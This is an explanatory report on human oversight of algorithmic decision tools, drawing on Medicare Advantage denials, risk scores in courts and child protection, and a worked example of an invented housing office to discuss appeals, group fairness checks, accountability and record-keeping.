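| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8% |

Appeals succeeded most often for nursing facilities, but insurers reversed only two in every 100 decisions on those facilities, compared with about eight in 100 on long-term care hospitals. Even a successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm, because a denial delayed care by five to six days on average.

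### What is known about the algorithm's part

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests. Its algorithm, nH Predict, uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials, but they also reversed 95% of all appealed nursing facility denials, so the cause of the reversals was not specific to naviHealth.

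*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of nursing facility requests in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. An internal presentation described staff completing nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide on admissions, and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

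UnitedHealthcare also tested a separate model that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. Minutes of a 2021 meeting recorded faster handling and more denials. The subcommittee's staff noted that clinicians still made the denials, but that those who used the model denied requests more often. UnitedHealthcare attributed the increase to evidence overlooked in the original reviews. An independent re-review of the extra denials could have tested that explanation.

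Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. A magistrate judge left open whether the tool made coverage decisions in her order of 9 March (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2026). She ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose and use, staff training, the appraisal and pay of care coordinators, and the work of its internal AI review board, but not the source code. Much of this would belong in an oversight record. The case had not reached trial by September, when the court gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

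Denials rose as UnitedHealthcare introduced new tools, but the public figures do not separate decisions made with an algorithm from those made without one, so readers cannot tell how many of the reversed denials an algorithm influenced. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using such technology.

The subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealthcare working group had discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group's stated aim of making the correct decision earlier is reasonable. But if the housing office could predict its 45 successful appellants and approved them at the start, the success rate of appeals would fall from 50% to zero, and the 75 people who never appeal would still be without a home.

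### Learning from each appeal

The housing office should link every complaint and appeal to the case record and to the version of the tool that produced the recommendation. Otherwise it may blame version 3.3 for an error that version 3.2 produced in the spring.

Someone who took no part in the original decision should decide the appeal. They should judge the file and the applicant's new evidence before seeing the tool's recommendation and the first officer's reasons, and should not rely on a summary from the same tool.

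If the appeal succeeds, she records the cause. For the 45 successful appeals, the results might be:

| Cause | Example | Appeals | What to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The latest payslip never reached the file | 16 | The upload form |
| Tool | The tool counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income | 14 | The software |
| Reviewer | The officer overlooked the landlord's letter | 10 | Training or workload |
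| Rule | Office guidance counted a benefit that the law excludes | 5 | The guidance |

The office should code all 45 refusals by where the error began, not under "reviewer" just because a reviewer accepted each one. It should note separately whether the officer could have spotted the error in the file. It also needs a code for people who win because their circumstances have changed. Someone who loses her job after a refusal, for example, may now qualify even though the first decision was right.

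The ICO advises organisations to analyse the outcomes of human interventions, because frequent changes to decisions may point to a fault in the system. Cause codes would show whether a fault is responsible. US regulators cannot yet routinely do even a rough version of this analysis. HHS OIG has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor.

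When an appeal reveals a fault, the office should look for other people the fault affected. In the redundancy example, staff would search all refusals made with the affected versions for cases involving a redundancy payment, whether or not the applicant complained. Suppose they find 90 such files besides the 14 successful appeals. Rereading them takes 30 hours and shows that 25 of the applicants qualified, a third of the 75 who qualified but never appealed. Rereading all 1,710 refusals without an appeal would take 570 hours.

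Using complaints and appeals as evidence of error works only if the office can search the documents and tool outputs in its case records. Staff should record which tool versions and dates their search covered, how many files they read, and when they corrected each decision. They may also need to consider suspending the tool.

### People who do not appeal

In 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, so the likelihood of an appeal may depend on more than the patient. The figures do not show which patients appeal least. In the housing office, people who are ill, have no adviser, read little English or fear annoying the authority that controls their housing probably appeal less often. Their files may well be complicated, which makes errors more likely. The office can check whether these groups appeal less by comparing appeal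 rates between applicants with and without an adviser, or between applicants who use different languages.

The cheapest outreach is a refusal letter that gives the officer's recorded reason. The office could also accept appeals by phone, let a support worker appeal on someone's behalf, and call people who have not replied.

It should judge this work by the number of extra errors it corrects. If phone calls bring in 100 more appeals and 20 of them succeed, 20 more people have the right decision, even though the success rate falls from 50% to 34%. A manager might conclude from the lower rate that the calls had encouraged hopeless cases.

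Automatic review needs no request from the applicant. But in Medicare Advantage it begins only after someone has appealed and lost, so it does not help people who never appeal. The housing office could have a second officer read certain refusals before the letter goes out, such as those where the applicant has no adviser and the file mentions illness. If there were 200 of these, the work would take 67 hours. The office would still have to offer human intervention on request for solely automated decisions, because the ICO treats it as a right that the person exercises, and checks the organisation initiates do not satisfy it.

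## Group-level checks: who bears the errors?

Suppose two applicants to the invented housing office each forget to send a current payslip. The officer phones one, gets the payslip and approves the application. She refuses the other without phoning and writes "no current payslip on file". That reason is true, and an auditor who read only the second file would see an ordinary refusal. If officers usually phone applicants from one group and refuse applicants from another, the auditor can discover this only by comparing many files.

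A group-level check makes that comparison. Groups can differ in what the tool recommends, how reviewers override it, what errors are left in the final decisions, and how many of those errors are corrected on appeal. The table divides the office's applicants into two invented groups, X and Y, and assumes that someone knows the right answer in every case. The totals match the earlier examples, with 300 wrong recommendations to refuse, 200 overrides (180 of them right) and 45 successful appeals.

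| Point of comparison | Measure | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Applications the tool recommends refusing | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |
| Recommendations | Recommended refusals that are wrong | 256 of 1,600 (16%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |
| Overrides | Recommended refusals overridden | 176 of 1,600 (11%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Overrides | Wrong refusals put right | 162 of 256 (63%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
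| Final errors | Wrong refusals remaining | 94 of 1,600 (5.9%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |
| Appeals | Remaining errors corrected | 41 of 94 (44%) | 4 of 26 (15%) |

### Measuring the tool and the reviewers

The override rates differ by five percentage points. A 95% interval for the difference between two rates is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

which here gives 5 ± 2.8 points, or about 2 to 8. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

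These rates still do not show that reviewers neglected group Y. The tool was wrong in 16% of its recommended refusals in X and 11% in Y, so perfect reviewers would have overridden exactly those shares, again leaving a five-point gap. The evidence of a problem is that the actual reviewers corrected 63% of the wrong refusals in X but only 41% in Y. The 95% interval for that 22-point gap runs from about 7 to 38 points.

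An auditor who tested only the tool would think that X was worse off, and one who tested only the reviewers would think that Y was. An auditor who looked only at the final decisions would see error rates of 5.9% for X and 6.5% for Y and find nothing wrong, because the two differences roughly cancel out. That may change. If a new version of the tool cut its error rate for X to 11% and reviewers still corrected 63% of the errors, X's final error rate would fall to about 4% while Y's stayed at 6.5%. An office that had never measured its reviewers separately would probably blame the new version for the gap.

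Appeals then create a gap between the groups even with the current tool, and similar success rates can hide it. Suppose 81 people from X and nine from Y appeal, and 51% and 44% of them win. So few people from Y appeal that 22 of its 26 remaining errors go uncorrected. After appeals, 3.3% of the recommended refusals in X and 5.5% of those in Y are uncorrected errors.

A real office would have to estimate most of these figures by re-reviewing a sample. If it sampled one in ten recommended refusals, only about four of the 40 files from Y would contain wrong recommendations. If reviewers had corrected two of those, the correction rate would be 50%, with an interval from 15% to 85%, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

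The office would do better to re-review all 400 files from Y and a random 400 from X, which would take 267 hours. It would find about 44 wrong recommendations in the Y files and 64 in the X files, just enough to detect a gap of 22 points, with an interval of about 4 to 41. To estimate its overall error rate from the same files, the office would have to count each X file four times, because it would have sampled only a quarter of that group.

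### Judges and risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation, which judges could ignore, to keep the defendant out of jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared sentences in the two years before and after the change, using defendants who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over the same period. Across the state, they found no evidence that the gap in sentences between Black and white defendants had changed, but they could not rule out a relative increase of 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences.

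The result was different among the half of judges whose sentences responded most to the score. In this group, the probability of incarceration rose by about four percentage points for Black defendants relative to white defendants, and their sentences became about 17% longer. The evidence for the first figure is weaker (p < 0.10) than for the second (p < 0.05). The increase arose partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac call the finding a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, since judges who respond strongly to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

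A before-and-after comparison shows what the tool changed, but not a gap that existed all along. Researchers can look for such a gap by comparing people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to the published article, found that Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than those of other defendants after allowing for the risk score, the sentence recommended by the guidelines, the judge and some personal characteristics. The judges may have known something relevant that the score left out. Still, an office that found such a gap among its own reviewers would want an explanation, even if the gap predated the tool.

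The same judges used their discretion to protect young people. Age weighs heavily in the score because young people reoffend more often. In a simulation where judges strictly followed the recommendations, the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was four points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, so this departure from the score was probably deliberate. Whether a gap between groups is unfair can therefore depend on whether the rules allow the reviewer to consider the characteristic that distinguishes them.

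Other studies of judges also found racial differences in overrides. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a similar result from a study by Ho. When the tool recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges gave it to Black offenders 6% less often than to similar white offenders, and the Black offenders spent on average a month longer in jail. The recommendations did reduce differences between men and women.

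These judges decided more harshly than a lenient recommendation advised, so an office should count overrides in each direction separately. Reviewers in the housing office might override the same share of recommendations for both groups, but mostly turn refusals into approvals for one group and approvals into refusals for the other.

Experiments can isolate people's reaction to a score by keeping the rest of the case the same. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* describes an experiment in which 340 judges each sentenced a defendant in a written case. The researchers varied only the defendant's wealth and whether the judge saw risk information. Judges who saw the risk information were less likely to incarcerate the relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the relatively poor one.

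Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report on an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people predicted reoffending with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made predictions more accurate on average and reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants. But the advice's effect differed by race among high-risk defendants. An office could miss such a difference if it compared only group averages, so it should also compare people with similar scores.

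Not every study finds a disparity. In the Dane County trial of a pretrial score, the score did not significantly change judges' error rates for any race or gender. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2024 review of 21 articles, in which Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently but said that few of the studies were of high quality.

### Child protection workers

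The evidence from child protection is more favourable to reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the Allegheny County hotline, where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. In a later version of the study, they compared 12,680 calls from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from after. They also calculated which calls the tool would have chosen on its own for the same number of investigations.

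| Who decided | Calls involving a Black child investigated | Other calls investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The tool did not change the racial gap, and the workers kept it smaller than it would have been under the tool alone. Results by neighbourhood were similar. Workers with the tool investigated 58% of calls about children in poorer areas and 57% of the others, while following the tool alone would have meant investigating 65% and 54%. Workers responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, but they also used other information, such as what the caller had told them.

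These rates measure investigations, not errors. If children in one group were in danger more often, equal investigation rates would leave more of them without help. The Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills (2026) comes closer to measuring errors because it tracked children's hospital visits. Harm was more common among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children when teams had no score, and the differences were about half as large when teams had one. These reductions are encouraging but far from certain, because none was statistically significant by the usual standard.

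Teams with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated as low-risk, bringing the rate close to that for other low-scoring children. The researchers did not detect a resulting increase in harm. Their calculations also suggest that the algorithm alone would have led to disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children, which the workers helped to prevent. An office cannot assume that its staff and its tool will offset each other's disparities in this way. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals kept favouring applicants from one country even when the tool was fair.

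### What the law allows

An office can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to each one. The law gives extra protection to some of this information, including ethnicity, religion and health, but not to age or sex.

In the UK, Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether they treat groups equally. They may not rely on this provision to make decisions about particular people, so the housing office should keep the monitoring data off reviewers' screens and give managers only totals. Anyone can give an organisation written notice to stop using their data this way. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the regulator (the ICO) used its March 2026 report on recruitment, based on work with more than 30 employers, to call for more robust checks on fairness and bias.

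In the EU, the AI Act originally gave only the providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended it to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may rely on it only exceptionally, where strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

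- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
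- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The amendment allows these checks but does not require users to make them. According to its preamble, bias can also result from the actions of the organisation using a system, so a check on reviewers' overrides may well qualify, although the text does not mention reviewers. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to have an outside auditor or the tool's supplier do the checks. The duty to delete data limits comparisons over several years, unless the office keeps anonymous totals such as "18 of 44" in its oversight record.

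### Missing answers, small groups and repeated tests

Even where the law permits a check, many people may not have given the necessary information. In the Colorado trial, ethnicity was unknown for 34% of children, and Stevenson and Doleac had to leave two Virginia counties out of their racial comparison for lack of data on race. If 100 of the 400 people in group Y had left the question blank, the office would have to calculate Y's override rate from the other 300. That rate could be anything from 0%, if all 24 overrides were among those 100, to 8%, if none were. The office should report how many files lack an answer and check whether those files have an unusual override rate.

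Even a large study can include too few people from a small group to draw conclusions about them. In the Colorado trial, only 3.6% of the children, or about 170, were recorded as Black, and they were divided between teams with and without the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not report whether workers handled faulty scores differently by race, because the sample was too small for useful estimates.

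Groups also overlap. Officers might treat both women and disabled people fairly on average but still overlook evidence from disabled women. If group Y's 400 recommended refusals included 20 disabled women, only about two of those 20 refusals would be wrong in a typical year, too few for a statistical test to reveal much. The office could combine several years of data, if the tool and rules have stayed the same, or have someone read all 20 files closely.

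Comparing many groups creates the opposite problem, because some gaps will appear by chance. If the office makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the gaps is real, the probability that at least one will pass the usual 5% test is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The organisation should choose a few main comparisons before looking at the results and write them into the oversight plan. Staff can still explore other differences, but should test any surprising one on new data before relying on it. Repeating the same test every month increases the risk of a false alarm.

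### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Suppose the housing office has 1,000 applicants from each of two districts. In the east, 500 do not qualify, compared with 200 in the west.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who do not qualify | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended refusals that are right | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Applicants who qualify | 500 | 800 |
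| Qualified applicants the tool recommends refusing | 100 (20%) | 40 (5%) |

The tool's refusal recommendations are equally reliable in both districts, so it satisfies a definition of fairness called predictive parity. But it is four times as likely to recommend refusing a qualified applicant from the east as one from the other district. It therefore fails another definition, equalised odds, which requires the districts to have equal error rates among people who qualify and equal error rates among people who do not.

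The supplier could cut the wrong recommendations in the east to 25, or 5% of qualified applicants. If the tool still identified the same 400 unqualified people, 94% of its recommended refusals in the east would be right, compared with 80% in the west, so it would no longer satisfy predictive parity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that an imperfect tool cannot normally meet both definitions when the groups have different underlying rates.

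The choice of fairness measure matters when interpreting the evidence. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the review's conclusion rests on predictive parity and that using equalised odds might have led to a different one.

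For the housing office, the share of qualified people it wrongly refuses seems the better main measure, because those people bear the harm. The office should also publish how often its refusals are right, and state its choice of main measure in the oversight plan before anyone knows which measure makes the office look better.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap between groups is first a reason to investigate its cause. Requiring reviewers to override the tool at the same rate for X and Y would be a poor response, because the tool makes more mistakes about one group than the other. Accusing reviewers of prejudice would also be premature.

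The office could begin by sorting the wrong recommendations by type of error. The results might be:

| Error in the recommendation | Put right in X | Put right in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date income | 150 of 200 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Letter that needed translation | 12 of 56 (21%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Total | 162 of 256 (63%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |

Reviewers corrected income errors equally well in both groups. They rarely corrected errors involving untranslated letters, which made up over half of the errors in Y but less than a quarter of those in X. If Y had had the same mix of errors as X, reviewers would have corrected about 61% of Y's errors, so the missing translations explain nearly all of the gap in correction rates.

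This would clear the reviewers of most of the suspicion, but it would not excuse the office. People in Y would still be losing homes because nobody had translated their letters, and under UK law a practice that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage can be indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it. The office can now also look for other affected applicants by searching for untranslated letters, without selecting files by ethnicity.

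If the gap remained within each type of error, the office would need to check who handled the files, since one overworked officer might have received most of those from Y. The office could also test reviewers directly with pairs of fictional files that are identical except for a name suggesting membership of X or Y, randomly assigning the two versions to different officers. With 60 test files a year, 30 for each group, and a detection rate of about 70%, the gap would have to exceed roughly 23 points to be distinguishable from chance. The office would probably need several years of tests to detect a smaller gap.

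## Who must act when a check fails

The invented housing office now knows that its reviewers rarely correct errors involving untranslated letters. An officer who learns this can get one letter translated and change one decision, but she cannot make the tool process Arabic and has no budget for translators. If the finding reaches only her, the office will correct one case and go on making the same mistake.

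The office needs someone accountable for the decision in each case, someone accountable for the tool, and someone accountable for the time, training, information and authority that reviewers get. In a small office, one person may have to do two of these jobs, and the oversight plan should record this.

### Who receives which finding

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can change the tool, the task or the organisation around it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

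In one hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for non-native English speakers, and these errors can lower their scores. When the hiring manager sees a warning about such errors, they can ignore that applicant's score, and they report the problem to a technician and a compliance officer. The technician compares scores across groups and can stop the scoring module. The compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and can also stop the module and suggest a fix.

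The example lists the manager's limited time as a risk, but none of its interventions gives the manager more time. The framework allows for such an intervention, since systemic oversight covers the organisation as well as the software. But an office that copied the example would have nobody to receive a finding that reviewers were overloaded. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down the roles for this case, they also noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Their trials of the template in four fields show that people can fill it in, but not that it reduces errors.

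The housing office could avoid both problems by stating what each person does with the same finding.

| Finding | Senior officer (cases) | Tool owner (tool) | Service manager (review arrangements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool counts redundancy payments as monthly income | Corrects the affected decisions | Gets the supplier to fix the software | Warns reviewers until the fix arrives |
| Reviewers miss errors in untranslated letters | Reopens cases with such letters | Makes the tool flag letters it cannot read | Pays for translation |
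| Reviewers miss 18 of 60 test cases | Nothing, because the applicants are fictional | Checks whether the explanations mislead | Checks caseloads and training |

Yorke notes that the UK's public transparency records name an accountable role rather than a person. That is reasonable for publication, but the internal record should also show who held the role on each date.

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

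In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made without a human, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He first argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. He also considers the task inherently difficult, because an organisation adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff, then asks those staff to find the tool's mistakes.

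This premise is too strong as a general rule. It fits the bail judges whose overrides made results worse, but not the Allegheny County hotline workers who, according to a study Green himself cites, noticed many faulty scores. It is more convincing when people review predictions than when they check an income against a payslip.

The second premise is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable by giving false assurance. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is pointless if it makes no difference to sentences, and that if it does make a difference, it needs to be good enough to do so.

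His objection to the reasoning is sound, but one judgment cannot show how often a promise of human review gets a bad tool adopted. That would require comparing the tools that agencies adopt with and without human review policies. Agencies do have an incentive to rely on review, because adding a reviewer is often cheaper than fixing a tool. In the UK, the special rules on automated decisions also do not apply if the reviewer takes a real part in the decision.

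The third premise is that these policies shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system. The case shows that leaders can shift blame, but not how often they do. This premise does not depend on the first, because even excellent reviewers could draw attention away from whoever chose the tool.

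Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify in writing that the tool suits the decision and is trustworthy, and show with evidence that people can oversee it. The agency would test this oversight first with members of the public and then with real staff, and plan how to monitor it after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Green models this approval on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

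The main reply to Green is that well-designed review can work. Green partly agrees. He calls the limits of improved oversight an open question and considers the judge-first design promising. The remaining disagreement is largely about the burden of proof, as Green would assume review is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise.

The housing office could meet that burden fairly cheaply. Suppose that its reviewers decide 200 old applications that the tool recommends refusing, half of them wrongly. They correct 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and mistakenly override five of the 100 right ones. In a normal year, with 300 wrong recommendations and 1,700 right ones, the same rates would leave

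(300 − 180) + 85 = 205 errors,

compared with 300 if the office simply followed the tool. If the reviewers had mistakenly overridden 12 of the right recommendations, 324 errors would remain and the office should not rely on the review. The test would take 67 hours. A careful office would use more files, because the 95% interval for five in 100 runs from 2% to 11%, and review stops helping at about 10.6%.

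Reviewers may also take more care in a test than in routine work, so passing the test would justify starting, with checks to follow. Green's proposal has its own untested assumption that councillors and the public can judge such evidence well.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

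One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. Another case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the autopilot handed control to the pilots, as its certification allowed. The certification did not cover how pilots and automation worked together, so only the pilots could officially have failed.

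Operators sometimes escape blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. A housing reviewer is more exposed to blame because the file usually contains something she could have noticed.

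Elish studied a few famous accidents, but experiments suggest that the tendency is more general. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a harmful mistake by a bank's lending team. It was unclear which team member had caused the mistake. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. The cases were imaginary, and managers with careers to protect might behave differently, though they probably wouldn't hold the human less responsible.

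### Signing for a decision

The State of Oregon's form *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) asks reviewers to accept this blame in advance. It says that before releasing an AI system's output, a reviewer should honestly be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." The same instructions tell her only to scan the output and verify the facts that would do harm if wrong. She could follow them exactly, miss an error elsewhere, and already have accepted all the blame for it.

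The sentence appears in an example of low-risk internal work that does not affect anyone's rights. For uses that do affect rights, the State of Oregon's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) will probably include a testing plan with pass marks, conditions for withdrawing the tool and an incident plan, but the state is still working out the details. The state's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) makes agencies accountable for their employees' use of AI. The policy covers only generative and agentic AI, so it would apply to a housing tool that used a language model to write summaries but not to one that only calculated a score.

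There is a good case for personal sign-off. Only the reviewer knows whether she considered a letter from the applicant's landlord. If nobody signs, the applicant may be told that "the system" refused him, and each staff member may assume that someone else checked. A signature also gives a later investigator someone to ask.

Holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if the reviewer had a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and an AI system gave them one, two, four or six actions to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. People with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also have rejected all the actions, but hardly anyone did, and it would not have saved the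 drone. An "override" button that only sends the file to a manager who always refuses would likewise give the reviewer no real choice.

The housing office could have the reviewer and the service manager sign for different things. The reviewer would sign that she read the listed documents, was free to decide otherwise, and gave her own reason. Each month, the service manager would sign that reviewers had 20 minutes per file, had trained on the current version, and could override the algorithm without needing consent. The reviewer also needs a box for "I did not have enough time or information". Ticking it would send the case to a colleague and the complaint to the service manager.

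### Action rules

An action rule, written before anyone knows the result of a check, states which results require action, who must act and by when. Without one, a manager can dismiss a bad result as the product of a difficult quarter. Official documents leave most of the numbers to the organisation. Yorke found that a UK testing framework gives more than 80% acceptable outputs as an example threshold and suggests that public bodies record their own triggers for action. Under the EU's AI Act, users of high-risk systems will have to suspend them in certain risky situations.

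The housing office might adopt these two rules.

| | Too many wrong refusals | A repeated fault in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Re-review finds 11 or more errors in 200 accepted refusals | Staff confirm the same fault in three cases, whether from reviews, appeals or complaints |
| Who acts | Service manager | Tool owner |
| First action | Re-review another 600 files within six weeks | Suspend the tool for that type of application the same day |
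| Next action | Retrain reviewers or cut caseloads if they missed evidence in the file; change the tool if it misled them | Restart only after the corrected tool passes a test on old files |
| Past cases | Search for others with the same cause | Reopen every refusal the fault may have affected |

The threshold of 11 errors is a compromise. If 3% of accepted refusals were wrong, which the office might consider tolerable, chance would trigger the first rule in about one sample in 25. If 8% were wrong, the rule would detect the problem 93% of the time. The 13 errors in the earlier example would trigger it. A lower threshold would catch more problems, but staff would more often reread 600 files unnecessarily, which takes 200 hours.

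The second rule needs no statistics, because three confirmed cases prove that the fault exists. In the redundancy example, it would have stopped the tool after the third successful appeal, before the total reached 14. The oversight plan already lets a reviewer halt the tool after finding a fault in three files, but this rule requires the tool owner to act even if three different people each found one case.

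Neither threshold applies to correcting individual decisions. If re-review finds a single wrong refusal, that applicant gets a new decision.

Managers may be tempted to reclassify an eleventh error as a difference of judgement, so someone outside the service should settle disputed counts. A manager who departs from a rule should record why. The office also needs enough reviewers to cope if it suspends the whole tool. Three full-time reviewers could barely keep up with the applications, and an office with only two would be under strong pressure to restart a faulty tool.

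### Approving the tool again after an update

Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should reassess their oversight procedures whenever they update the system. An unchanged accuracy figure is not enough to approve a new version. In Yorke's experiment, eight set-ups of the same model had almost equal accuracy but disagreed on 24.3% of the questions. Even a single set-up, run five times without changes, labelled 5.4% of the questions inconsistently.

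Before switching from version 3.2 to 3.3, the housing office could test both on the same 1,000 old applications, running each version twice to see how much the results vary by chance. Suppose the new version corrects 30 recommendations but gets 30 others wrong that the old version got right. Its accuracy is the same, but reviewers now face 30 errors of a kind they may never have seen. Officers should read all 60 files, and the service manager should update the training before the tool owner approves the switch.

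Any change that could alter a recommendation or the information reviewers see needs this treatment, but a cosmetic change such as a new logo does not. The contract should require the supplier to announce such changes and keep the version fixed until the office agrees to them. Yorke accessed the model by a general name rather than a dated version, so she could not tell how much of the difference between her spring and autumn runs came from changes to the model over time.

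### Keeping and reading the records

An office that deletes case records after six months cannot find the other victims of a fault it discovers after a year. But the files contain people's debts and illnesses, and data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need them. The housing office might keep each case record for three years or until any appeal or court case ends, whichever is later. It could keep the oversight plan, the list of tool versions and anonymous check results for as long as it uses the tool and for several years afterwards. Three years is a guess, and a real office would start from the legal deadlines for challenging its decisions.

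Access to the records should depend on the job. An appeal officer needs the whole file. The tool owner needs the documents that the tool misread but not the reviewer's name. The supplier can usually work from examples without personal details. Applicants should be able to see the record of their own case, except information about other people. Oregon's rules for sensitive data also call for regular access reviews and a log of every access, which would let the housing office notice a manager browsing one officer's files.

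Oversight records also show in detail how staff work. If a manager disciplines an officer who wrote, "I was unsure whether this letter was genuine, but accepted it," the officer's colleagues will learn to leave out their doubts, and perhaps to follow the tool whenever an override could look bad. The records will become tidier and less useful. The evidence for this is indirect, but Polish counsellors' fear of getting into trouble over overrides is consistent with it.

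The EDPS checklist says that failures should lead to a search for underlying causes, "not scapegoating". A total ban on using the records against staff would go too far, since an officer might take bribes or repeatedly invent reasons for files she never opened. The office could limit disciplinary use to dishonesty and to serious neglect that continues after the officer has had training and a reasonable caseload. Someone outside the officer's line of management would have to approve access to the records for discipline, and the office would tell staff this rule before they wrote their first entry.
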